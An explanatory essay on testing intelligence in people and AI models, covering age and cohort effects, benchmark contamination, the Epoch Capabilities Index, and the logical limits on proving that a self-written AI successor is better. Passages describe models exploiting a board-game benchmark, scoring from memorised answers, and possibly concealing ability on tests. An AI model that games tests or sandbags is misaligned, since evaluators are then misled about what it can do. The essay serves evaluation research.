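These studies used different tests and different kinds of people, and both affect the results. *Does higher education hone cognitive functioning and learning efficacy?* (2017) found that performance peaked at 17 among people who had finished only high school and at 22 among those with a bachelor's degree, close to each group's usual graduation age. This suggests that the peak partly reflects how recently people were studying. The 2026 study also found that individuals varied widely around the average, so a tester can't assume that a particular 60-year-old has declined.

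If a 25-year-old reasons better and a 60-year-old knows more, the weights given to reasoning and knowledge determine who gets the higher overall score. The previous edition of the Woodcock-Johnson gave the tests in its general intelligence score different weights at different ages. LaForte and colleagues say the new edition weights them equally, because a reanalysis showed that the two methods gave almost perfectly correlated scores. Equal weights also make comparisons across ages easier to interpret, because with weights that change by age, two people with identical results on every test could get different totals.

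### Ageing and year of birth

Most curves showing ability rising and falling with age come from testing people of different ages at about the same time. A 75-year-old tested in 2026 was born in 1951 and a 25-year-old in 2001, so they differ in schooling, health and much else besides age. Average scores rose by about 3 IQ points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. If the 75-year-olds score 20 points below the 25-year-olds, and scores rose at that rate over the 50 years between their births, the Flynn effect would account for 15 of the 20 points. Gains have slowed or reversed in some countries since the 1990s, so the real share is uncertain.

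*Cognition in Healthy Aging*, a review, describes one of the earliest studies of ageing, in which Jones and Conrad gave the army's test to 1,191 people aged between 10 and 60. Age made little difference to scores in arithmetic and general information, but more to scores in number series and verbal analogies. This could reflect the decline in reasoning that later studies found. Differences between generations could also produce much the same pattern, because the Flynn effect has been strongest in abstract reasoning and weak in arithmetic and general knowledge. The study cannot separate the two explanations because it tested everyone only once.

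Longitudinal studies test the same people repeatedly, so the year of birth stays constant. But people who are ill or failing are more likely to drop out, which makes decline look smaller. Practice can also hide decline. When people took a second version of 16 timed Woodcock-Johnson tests, usually within hours, LaForte and colleagues found an average change of less than 0.3 standard deviations on 15 of them. On the remaining test, which involves rapidly pronouncing the sounds of letters, scores rose by more than half a standard deviation.

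Even a longitudinal study may not show whether people are more able at one age than at another. In *Cognitive Change Before Old Age (11 to 70) Predicts Cognitive Change*, people took the same test at 11 and 70, and the change in their scores predicted how their abilities changed from 70 to 82. The study measured change as the difference between each person's later score and the score expected from their earlier one. This shows who rose or fell relative to the rest, but not whether the average person was more able at 70 than at 11.

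A tester who only wants to know which of two people is more able today doesn't have to separate these causes. If the 75-year-old scores lower on a fair test, the score reflects lower present ability, whether the cause is ageing or a worse school in the 1950s. The causes matter when the tester uses old scores. Suppose two people each had an IQ of 100 at age 25, one in 1950 and the other in 2000. If average scores rose by 3 points a decade between those years, the first person would have scored about 85 by the standards of 2000. Researchers still disagree about how much of this rise reflects greater general ability and how much reflects familiarity with the kinds of problem that tests use.

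### Which comparisons are sound

An IQ comparison is sound when both people took the same test at about the same age and were scored against the same group. Comparing a child's IQ with an adult's shows only who ranks higher among people their own age. If the child and the adult answer the same questions under the same conditions, the tester can compare their results directly, but those results may reflect schooling as well as intelligence.

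When two people answer different questions, the tester needs a scale that links the two sets of questions and should allow for error in the scores. The Woodcock-Johnson's general score has a reliability of 0.96 for ages 6 to 9 and 0.97 for ages 20 to 49, according to LaForte and colleagues. If the scale in the example were equally reliable, the standard error would be 2.4 points for the girl's score, 2.6 for the teacher's, and about 3.5 for the gap between them. The teacher's 11-point lead is more than three times the gap's standard error, so a bad day for the girl is unlikely to explain it.

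The teacher's lead is less certain if the scale is biased. Suppose the questions favour adults by 5 points, as in the vocabulary example, and errors in the links between age groups favour them by another 4, which is about what an error of 0.45 Rasch units would produce on the W scale. The teacher's true lead would then be only 2 points, too small for the tester to tell who was ahead. The same errors would reduce the average 25-year-old's lead over the average eight-year-old from 35 points to 26, which is still large. A linked scale can therefore support a conclusion about a wide gap, but not about a narrow one unless somebody has tested scalar invariance between those ages.

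## What a score from outside does and does not show

Every method so far judges an agent by its behaviour. A tester can ask fair questions, mark the answers correctly and put the scores on a sound scale without learning anything about how the examinee reached those answers. If something quite unintelligent could give the same answers, the tester would need to know more than the score to judge whether the examinee is intelligent.

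Turing thought behaviour was enough to judge whether a machine thinks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) explains that he replaced the question of whether machines can think with his imitation game because the concept of thinking was hard to define. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had objected that a machine could not equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, nobody could be sure that another person thinks without being that person. People judge one another by conversation, and he proposed treating machines the same way. He imagined a judge asking the author of a sonnet why "a summer's day" is better than "a spring day", and then asking about the answer.

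### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass Turing's test without being intelligent. Its makers choose a length for the conversation, say an hour, and write down every sensible conversation of that length. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with the whole exchange so far and types the next line. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's, but Block thought the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that the intelligence in its replies would belong to the people who wrote the list.

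Block's argument seems right about the meaning of "intelligent", which depends partly on how an agent produces its answers. It is much less of a problem for a tester, because the list would be impossibly large. Claude Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible messages. Once the judge has typed 270 characters, or about 50 words, there are about $2^{270} \approx 2 \times 10^{81}$ plausible messages. The list needs a reply to each, so it would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms (about $10^{80}$).

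Block knew that nobody could build the machine, but argued that his conclusion only required it to be possible in principle. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber answered in 2007 that a judge can safely assume the machine fits inside the universe. Given that assumption, a fairly short conversation can rule out a stored list with very high probability, much as a few rounds of questions can expose a cheat in an interactive proof.

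A smaller list could cover only the most likely questions. If it covers 90 percent of the questions the tester might ask, the chance that it covers all of 50 questions picked at random is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 percent. If it covers 99 percent, the chance is about 61 percent, so the tester should draw questions from a range too large for any list. For example, there are about $8 \times 10^{39}$ ways to pick two 20-digit numbers, so an examinee that correctly multiplies several random pairs must be calculating. A pocket calculator can do this too, so fresh questions can rule out a stored list but don't show how broad the examinee's abilities are.

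### Answers the examinee has seen before

Language models learn from large amounts of public text, which may include the questions and answers of tests they later take. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task comes from a real bug that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 public software projects. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its changes.

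OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The researchers had GPT-5 question three other models to find out what they had memorized about the tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix after seeing a short extract from the task. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from another task word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its fix from the task's identification code alone. The comment is especially good evidence of memorization because comments don't affect how a program runs, so a model that had worked out the fix itself would have had no reason to use the same wording.

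Models also earned marks from memory that they could hardly have earned by skill alone. The tests for one task required an option called `edit_only`, which the description never mentioned. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning showed that it remembered when the project had introduced the option. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent), or about 16 percent of the whole set. If those 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84 percent. The best model already scored 80.9 percent, so real improvement could raise the score only slightly.

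OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of its tasks are broken. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If broken tasks always caused failures, no model could have scored far above 70 percent, so models must have passed some of them. Some tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. On others, the models may have guessed or remembered requirements that the description left out.

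Passing the tests does not guarantee good work either. The AI evaluator METR asked four maintainers of three of the software projects to review pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of the changes (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026).

A tester can estimate the effect of memory by comparing a model's scores on old tasks with its scores on equally hard tasks written after it was trained. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of the old tasks and 60 percent of the new ones. If it remembered a share $m$ of the old answers and solved 60 percent of the remaining tasks, then $m + 0.6(1-m) = 0.8$, and $m$ is one half. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish checks for leaked answers, the hidden requirements in its tests, and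 a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Both scores are useful because a model with an overall score of 80 percent could do much worse on tasks it has never seen.

### Skill that comes from training

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a high score on fresh questions can also mislead. With enough practice, even an agent that learns very slowly can become skilled at a particular task. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently an agent acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Suppose A wins 70 percent of its card games after 100,000 practice games, and B wins 65 percent after only 50 practice games. A is the better player, but B's progress is far more impressive. To find out which learns better, the tester could teach both a game neither has played and compare their results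 after the same amount of practice.

Chollet's own test, ARC, uses puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and the examinee must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require little knowledge beyond objects, counting and simple geometry, so that examinees start from roughly the same place. According to Aguilera Briones, the best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24 percent of a private set that people find easy. Those puzzles came from ARC's harder second edition. Larger commercial models had passed that score by the end of the year. A third edition replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules the player has to discover.

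Developers can generate thousands of similar puzzles and train a model on them, so a test meant to measure learning may gradually come to measure practice instead. It is also unclear what should count as experience. A language model has read far more text than any person could, but a person has spent years seeing and handling objects, with a brain shaped by evolution. There is no agreed way to convert one kind of experience into the other, so Chollet's measure is hard to calculate exactly, though a tester can still compare how quickly two agents learn the same new game.

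The purpose of the test determines whether the source of a skill matters. A patient has little reason to care how many operations it took a surgeon to become good, but a company choosing someone for work that nobody has done before should care a great deal about how candidates gained their skills. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check a strong claim, that AI systems already had general intelligence because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim held up only under definitions based on performance, and not under Chollet's definition or one that compares a system with the full range of human mental abilities.

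### Cues from the tester

In the early 1900s a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner did not know the answer or was out of the horse's sight. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans stopped tapping when they straightened up at the right number. The owner had not intended to cheat and seems to have been unaware of the signals.

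A tester who doesn't know the answer can't give it away, but can still help the examinee find it. A mathematician who spends weeks telling a model which of its ideas look promising is contributing to the proof, even without knowing how it will end. The questions may also contain cues, for example if the correct option in a multiple-choice test is usually the longest. The tester can check for this by giving an examinee the options without the questions. If guessing among four options would give 25 percent and the examinee scores 40 percent, something other than knowledge of the subject is helping it.

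An examinee may also find weaknesses in the test that the tester missed. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break a board game benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. A trick like this can take real ingenuity, but it makes the score a poor measure of how well the model plays board games. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it blocks internet access and deletes each software project's later history so that models can't look up the fix that people wrote.

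### Tests made for people

Because of the general factor, a person's IQ score is evidence about abilities the test did not measure. David Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo argued in 2012 that this reasoning fails for machines, since a very small program, such as one Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003, can do well on many IQ tests. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) contrasts their view with that of Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, who proposed using IQ tests to measure machine intelligence after machines had won contests in single domains. Detterman's proposal is more reasonable for a system that was not built to take IQ tests. But someone would still have to show that the system's score predicts its other abilities as well as a person's score does.

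Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also describe an experiment that gave people and simple learning programs the same exercises, with the display and controls adapted to each. The people did not clearly score higher. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo took this as a sign that the prototype failed to measure intelligence properly, rather than that the programs were as intelligent as people. This was sensible because everybody already knew that the people were more intelligent, but a tester who doesn't know which agent is more intelligent can't check a test this way.

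Comparing a person's score with a machine's requires measurement invariance, as comparing a child's with an adult's does, but the evidence suggests that it does not hold between people and machines. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* puts people and AI models on one scale but calls this "arguably quite objectionable", because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. If question 1 is much easier than question 2 for people but much harder for models, no single pair of difficulties can fit both groups. The paper therefore also tries a version with four separate skills.

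Researchers have not agreed on how many underlying abilities explain differences between language models. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found three and another that found one, and suggests that AI may need different tests from people, just as children and adults do. A language model with an "IQ of 130" has answered as many questions correctly as a person with that IQ, but that alone doesn't show it can do the other things such a person can do.

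### What the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates

The Epoch Capabilities Index compares AI models mainly with one another. Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks and works out which are harder by comparing the scores of models that have taken several of them. The index uses Rasch's formula with a whole benchmark in place of a single question, and gives each benchmark its own slope, which sets how steeply scores rise with a model's capability. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It gives every other model an estimate and a range that should contain the true value with 90 percent probability.

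The same lead can look large on one benchmark and small on another. The first edition of ARC and WeirdML both have a difficulty of about 145. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25 to 72 percent on ARC but only from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML. On the same curve, a model at 160 would score about 96 percent on ARC, so this edition would barely distinguish between models above that level.

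A single number summarizes a model's benchmark results surprisingly well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also reports strong positive correlations in a study of 39 models and 14 benchmarks. The variation left after removing the main factor is partly a matter of style. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is named after one such pattern, associated with Anthropic's Claude models.

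But these correlations don't prove that models have a general ability like the one psychologists infer in people. Krakauer's models date from 2019 to 2025, and newer ones usually have more computing power and data, and better training. Almost any two skills that improve over time will be correlated in such a group, just as shoe size and vocabulary are among children of different ages. The correlations might be much weaker among models released in the same month, which testers often want to compare.

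Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of a point depends on the assumptions of the statistical model, as it does for IQ. Epoch also warns that specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their field, and that developers can raise a model's score by optimising it for the benchmarks. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. A higher index is good evidence that a model does better on these benchmarks, but much weaker evidence that it does better on work unlike any of them.

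### Easy questions asked repeatedly

An average score can also hide how an agent's failures are spread. Models that prove famous theorems sometimes fail at tasks most people can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how often this happens, using 544 prompts in groups of four closely related versions. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign.

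The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and related versions of a prompt, the five averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. These models could nearly always answer correctly at least once in four tries, so most of their failures did not come from a complete lack of the skill.

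Small error rates matter when a task has many steps. A model that gets each step right 97 percent of the time has a 22 percent chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake, if its errors are independent and it doesn't notice and correct them. A tester choosing an agent to work unsupervised may therefore care more about consistency than about the hardest problem the agent has solved.

The exam doesn't show how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues started each group with a prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Choosing prompts this way makes models look less reliable than they would on ordinary easy questions. To show that people are more consistent than models, a tester would need to give people the same prompts and require the same consistency from them.

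Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text questions. Kelly and colleagues' choice of prompts can't fully explain this. *HumanSightBench (2026)* designed its 2,876 questions to be easy for people before testing models on them, and it also found consistent weaknesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense (2026)* classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual reasoning tasks. Perception caused 53 percent of the failures and abstract reasoning only 5 percent, while most of the rest came from failing to infer things that the picture did not show directly. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80 percent of those models failed for the same reason. A tester who compared the models' answers might therefore take a shared error as evidence that the answer was correct.

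A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture may have poor vision rather than poor intelligence. To check, the tester could describe the picture in words and ask again. If the model then answers correctly, its problem is with seeing. It would still be a bad choice for a job that depends on pictures, but the miscount would be weak evidence about how well it reasons.

### Low scores and hidden ability

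An examinee can always do worse than it is able to, so its score doesn't show that it can't do better. But if the questions are fresh, the marking is correct and nobody gives away the answers, the score shows that the examinee has at least that much ability, unless it was lucky.

A low score may have nothing to do with the examinee's effort. In February 2026, Epoch AI improved the software and tools it uses to run SWE-bench Verified and retested important models. Their scores rose significantly, although the models had not changed. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give the much more serious example of Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome, which leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed. Others assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. Before then, she would have scored zero on any ordinary intelligence test.

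Some people do badly on purpose, for example to get compensation for a brain injury that they don't have. Psychologists can sometimes detect this with a simple memory test. The examiner shows a person 50 pictures, then pairs each one with a new picture and asks which of the two the person saw before. Somebody who remembers nothing and guesses should get about 25 right. The chance of getting 17 or fewer is

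$$\sum_{k=0}^{17} \binom{50}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{50} \approx 0.016,$$

or about 1.6 percent. A score this low suggests that the person recognised many of the pictures and deliberately chose the wrong ones. Somebody who got all 50 wrong would have shown as much knowledge as somebody who got them all right.

The 1.6 percent is the chance that someone who remembers nothing would score 17 or below, not the chance that someone with such a score is honest. Suppose that one examinee in ten is faking, that half of the fakers score 17 or below, and that all the honest examinees remember nothing. In a group of 1,000, about 50 fakers and 15 honest people would score that low, so the chance that a low scorer is faking would be about 77 percent. It would be higher if some of the honest people remembered a little, because they would be less likely to score so low.

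The test mainly catches people who think that somebody with a bad memory would get nearly everything wrong. A cleverer examinee would realise that a person who remembers nothing still gets about half the answers right by guessing, and would aim for around 25, which the examiner could not distinguish from honest guessing. An examinee who wanted to seem only slightly impaired could aim higher. So the test works least well on the examinees who understand it best, which is a serious weakness if the tester suspects the examinee is more intelligent than the tester. AI systems might also conceal what they can do, so a low score from one does not prove low ability.

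A tester can reduce the risk of underrating an examinee by trying several kinds of instructions, tools and rewards and using the best result. But the best of many results is partly luck. If an examinee has a 50 percent chance on each of 20 questions and takes ten such tests, its best score will average about 13, even if none of the changes made a difference. The tester should therefore repeat the arrangement that scored highest with new questions, and use only the second score.

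## Proving that a successor is more intelligent

A tester that built the examinee can study its design as well as its behaviour. For example, an AI system might write a new version of itself and have to decide whether to let it take over. Such a new or modified agent is the tester's successor. The tester may be unable to reverse a bad choice once the successor is in charge, so it would like a guarantee before handing over control. A proof about the successor's design might provide that guarantee, which past successes can't.

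A 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, *Can we create a function that provably predicts the optimization power*, argues that it is impossible to prove a successor is more intelligent unless the tester can control the world the successor will act in. The post describes an AI that wants to replace itself with something better. The AI would have to run the new program for a very long time to see how well it does in the distant future, so it wants a function that reads a program and returns its optimisation power, a measure of how unlikely the program's results would be by chance. The post gives two reasons to doubt that anyone could write this function. Rice's theorem limits what one program can find out about others, and the world may contain something that works against the function.

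### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program does better than the current version. The theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others lack.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, construct a case in which any such test fails. Suppose the tester has an approval program that reads the current agent and a proposed successor and always answers "accept" or "reject". To keep things simple, an agent scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1, and it scores 0 if it does anything else, including running forever. The current agent scores 0. Someone then proposes a successor that works as follows:

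1. It runs the approval program on the current agent and itself.
2. If the answer is "accept", it outputs 0.
3. If the answer is "reject", it outputs 1.

Suppose a successor runs the tester's approval program on the successor's own code and outperforms the tester only if the program rejects it. The tester gains nothing by accepting this successor and turns down a real improvement by rejecting it. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The tester could add a special rule for this successor, but the revised approval program would fail on another one.

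Randomising the approval program doesn't help. If a randomised program were right at least two times in three on every pair of agents, the tester could work through all the possible coin tosses and take the more likely answer. That method would always be right, which is impossible. Keeping the approval program secret makes it harder for a rival to write the troublesome successor, but the successor still exists. Moser and colleagues also prove that a tester can't always find an improvement in a list that contains some, even if it can read the code that generates the list.

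A reader of the 2009 post replied that Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs in special cases. Every method fails on some programs, but the tester's successor doesn't have to be one of them. This is a good reply, because the tester can choose a successor that it is able to analyse. For example, checking every possible game can prove that a particular noughts-and-crosses program never loses.

A time limit also makes a guarantee possible. If the tester considers a fixed number of candidates and counts only what each does within a set number of steps, it can run them all. The troublesome successor then fails, because it would have to run the whole test inside itself and would run out of time. But the guarantee covers only the score within the limit, and Moser and colleagues show how far that score can differ from real ability. Suppose the current agent can solve ten tasks but takes too long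 on all of them, so it scores 0. Its successor solves one task quickly, solves eight slowly and fails one. The tester accepts it because it scores 1, although it can solve only nine tasks. After five such replacements, the latest agent solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five. The score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from ten to five. The tester would notice the loss if it occasionally repeated the test with a longer limit.

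### A world that acts against the forecast

In the post's thought experiment, a powerful being called Mu offers a player a box containing 20 red and 20 green balls. The player designs a machine and puts it in the box, where it switches on after ten minutes and then has ten minutes to remove as many red balls as it can. The player has to bet on whether it will remove more or fewer than five, and uses the evaluation function to decide. Unknown to the player, Mu has a copy of the function and runs it on the machine before the machine switches on. Mu destroys the machine if the rating is high and removes the red balls on the machine's behalf if the rating is low, so the function is wrong in both cases.

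This problem remains even in special cases. If the machine were a mechanical arm so simple that the player could predict its every movement, Mu would still make the rating wrong. A player who knew about Mu could win by betting against the function, but only until Mu found out. If Mu acts after learning the bet, neither bet can win, however intelligent or knowledgeable the player is.

Some readers thought this made the example pointless, since a being that undoes whatever the player gets right can defeat any method. The author replied that Mu doesn't have to be supernatural, because a burglar could copy the function from a hard disk. That seems right, since spammers who get hold of a spam filter can rewrite their messages until they get through.

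Another reader suggested judging a program by its average performance over many goals and environments. If Mu is present in one environment in 1,000, it can change a program's average success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a successor with a clear lead will keep it. The author wanted a stricter standard, under which a better program does no worse in any physically plausible environment and does better in some. But no successor can meet this standard if hostile environments count as plausible, just as no agent can if every computable environment counts. Comparing worst cases doesn't help, because a nearby supernova would destroy every program before it could do anything.

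The average is the better standard, although it gives the tester an estimate rather than a guarantee. The tester has to decide how much weight to give each environment, and the chance of meeting something like Mu may not stay at one in 1,000, because many more people would study an approval test that decided which AI system ran a bank than one for an obscure program. Proofs require such assumptions too. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an agent has to assume some probabilities about its environment before it can prove anything about that environment, so its proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

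### Simulating a world that contains the tester

Another reply to the post was that the tester could copy the world, including Mu, into a simulation and see how the successor does there. This works well if the tester is outside the world it simulates. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his mind, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. Emmy has to be smaller than her world, so she can't store a complete and detailed model of it.

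A memory with ten on-off switches can be in 1,024 different states. A world that contains only this memory and one more switch can be in 2,048, so the memory can't hold a different record for each state of the world. A complete simulation of the world would also have to include the computer that runs it, the simulation on that computer, and so on without end.

A tester can estimate a successor's performance with a simulation that leaves things out, much as engineers can test a wing in simulated air without simulating every molecule. But the tester can't guarantee anything that depends on what the simulation omits. The reader who suggested the simulation accepted that the result would be nearly worthless if Mu existed in the real world but not in the simulated one.

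The tester's size also limits what it can learn. In the standard Bayesian method, an agent starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out those that don't fit its observations. Many of this method's guarantees assume that the real world is on the list. Emmy can't store even one complete description of a world like hers, so those guarantees don't apply to her. A good model of the world can therefore give a tester good reasons to be confident, but not certain.

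### How complex a good predictor must be

Any agent that plans has to predict, so a tester might settle for proving that its successor predicts well. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) considers programs that try to guess the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. A predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. For every predictor, a slightly longer program can produce a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, by running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each guess. So a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to $n$ bits must have a complexity of at least roughly $n$ bits itself.

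Legg also proved that, beyond some value of $n$, nobody can prove that any particular predictor is this powerful. Suppose that such a proof existed for sequences of up to a million bits. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one of this kind, and output the predictor it was about. The program would be short, because it would need only the rules of proof and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write down. It would therefore serve as a short description of the predictor. But a predictor this powerful cannot have a short description, so no such proof exists. Legg estimates that proofs become impossible at around 1,000 bits.

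These results matter less in practice than they seem to, because the sequences they rely on take a very long time to compute. Legg shows that one simple predictor with unlimited time can learn every sequence whose $n$th digit takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute.

A tester also needs to prove only that its successor is better than the current agent, not how powerful it is, and this is sometimes easy. For any predictor, there is a sequence that it always gets wrong. A successor can predict this sequence for as long as the digits match it, and copy the original predictor once they don't. The successor can learn everything the original could, plus this sequence, and it never makes more than one extra mistake on any other. The tester could repeat this forever and prove an improvement every time. But each improvement is worth almost nothing, and the proof assumes that the sequence doesn't change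 in response to the predictions, as it would if Mu were choosing the digits.

### Approving actions in advance

A more useful successor would do things that the tester hadn't thought of. Arbital draws this conclusion from Vinge's principle, the limit on prediction that stops a weak chess player from foreseeing Deep Blue's moves. The tester has to approve the successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. It can't check each action, so it has to prove a general statement, such as "whatever action the successor takes will be a good one".

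Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is designed to search for proofs like this about its own code. Moser and colleagues explain that it rewrites itself only when it has proved that the change will raise its expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If its assumptions are true and its rules of proof are sound, it will never make a change that it should have expected to be harmful.

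This rule makes the machine miss infinitely many real improvements. In the simple scoring system above, the machine can prove that a successor scores 1 by running it until it stops. But to prove that the current agent scores 0, it may have to prove that the agent would run forever, and no consistent set of rules can prove this about every program that runs forever. So a Gödel machine that never changes may have no improvements available, or it may be unable to prove that the available ones would help.

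### The Löbian obstacle

A new problem arises if the successor also relies on proofs. Suppose the tester and its successor use the same axioms and rules, and each acts only when it can prove that an action is good. The tester knows that the successor will have proved each action good before taking it. To conclude that the action is good, the tester needs to prove that everything provable from those axioms and rules is true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that the tester can't prove this, even though it already relies on the same axioms and rules.

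The theorem concerns any statement $P$. If a system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", then it can prove $P$. With $\Box P$ standing for "$P$ is provable", this is

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

The proof uses a sentence $S$ that refers to itself: "If $S$ is provable, then $P$ is true." Suppose the system can prove that $P$ is true if it is provable. It can then reason as follows:

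1. If $S$ is provable, the system can also prove that $S$ is provable, because it can check the proof.
2. Putting $S$ together with the fact that $S$ is provable gives a proof of $P$.
3. If $P$ is provable, then by assumption $P$ is true.
4. So if $S$ is provable, $P$ is true. This is exactly what $S$ states, so the system has now proved $S$.
5. Since $S$ is provable, $P$ is true, and the system has proved $P$.

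Suppose that pressing a certain red button would be a disaster. If the tester could prove "if my system proves that pressing the button is good, then it is good", Löb's theorem implies that the tester could also prove that pressing the button is good. The same is true of every other action, so a system that fully trusted its own proofs would approve everything. A sound system therefore can't prove that all its own proofs are correct. The tester can trust the successor about an action that the tester has already proved good, but not about actions it hasn't thought of.

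Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to their paper, explains that handing over to a successor is harder than getting permission for a single action because the agent has to vouch in advance for every judgment the successor might make. It also points out that the agent can't vouch even for its own reasoning before the change, so the problem would arise with an exact copy.

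Löb's theorem can also lead an agent to make a bad choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and looks for proofs about what each choice would lead to. In one version, if the agent searches for long enough, it proves that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, so it takes the $5. The statement it proved is then true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. An agent deciding whether to hand over to a better successor might reject it for the same reason.

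### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution is for each successor to use a weaker system than its parent, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. If the first agent's system has 100 layers and each successor gives up one, none will be left after 100 handovers. Later agents might run faster, but each could prove less than its parent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed endless sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. But agents that trust their successors too readily can run into the procrastination paradox. An agent that wants a button pressed can leave this to its successor, which can leave it to the next one, and so on. Every agent then has a proof that the button will be pressed, but none of them ever presses it.

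Another option is to change the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* has agents reason about whether a statement is assertible (roughly, whether they are entitled to assert it). A system can then confirm its own soundness in this weaker sense, but the tester learns only that the successor's actions are assertibly good. The paper also considers limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite, which would prevent it from improving the protected parts. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the problem also affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent when agents can reason about self-referential sentences. It offers two logics that avoid this. Löb's theorem follows from a few ordinary assumptions about proof or belief, so any logic that allows such sentences and avoids the theorem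 has to weaken at least one of those assumptions.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) replaces proof with probability, for which Löb's theorem does not hold. The agents it describes choose the actions they would have wanted to commit to in advance. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent can therefore trust its later choices without knowing what they will be, as Vinge's principle requires.

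But the conditions are demanding. Each modification can change only one of the agent's choices. The agent must also value its best future action at least as highly as it would if it already knew which action that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The result also doesn't help a tester hoping for a better successor, because it describes an agent that has nothing to gain by changing.

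The obstacle is most serious for agents that refuse to act without a proof. People hire accountants without proving that all their sums will be right, and an agent that acts on good evidence can trust its successor in the same way, although it has to accept that it may be wrong.

### Alexander's theorem

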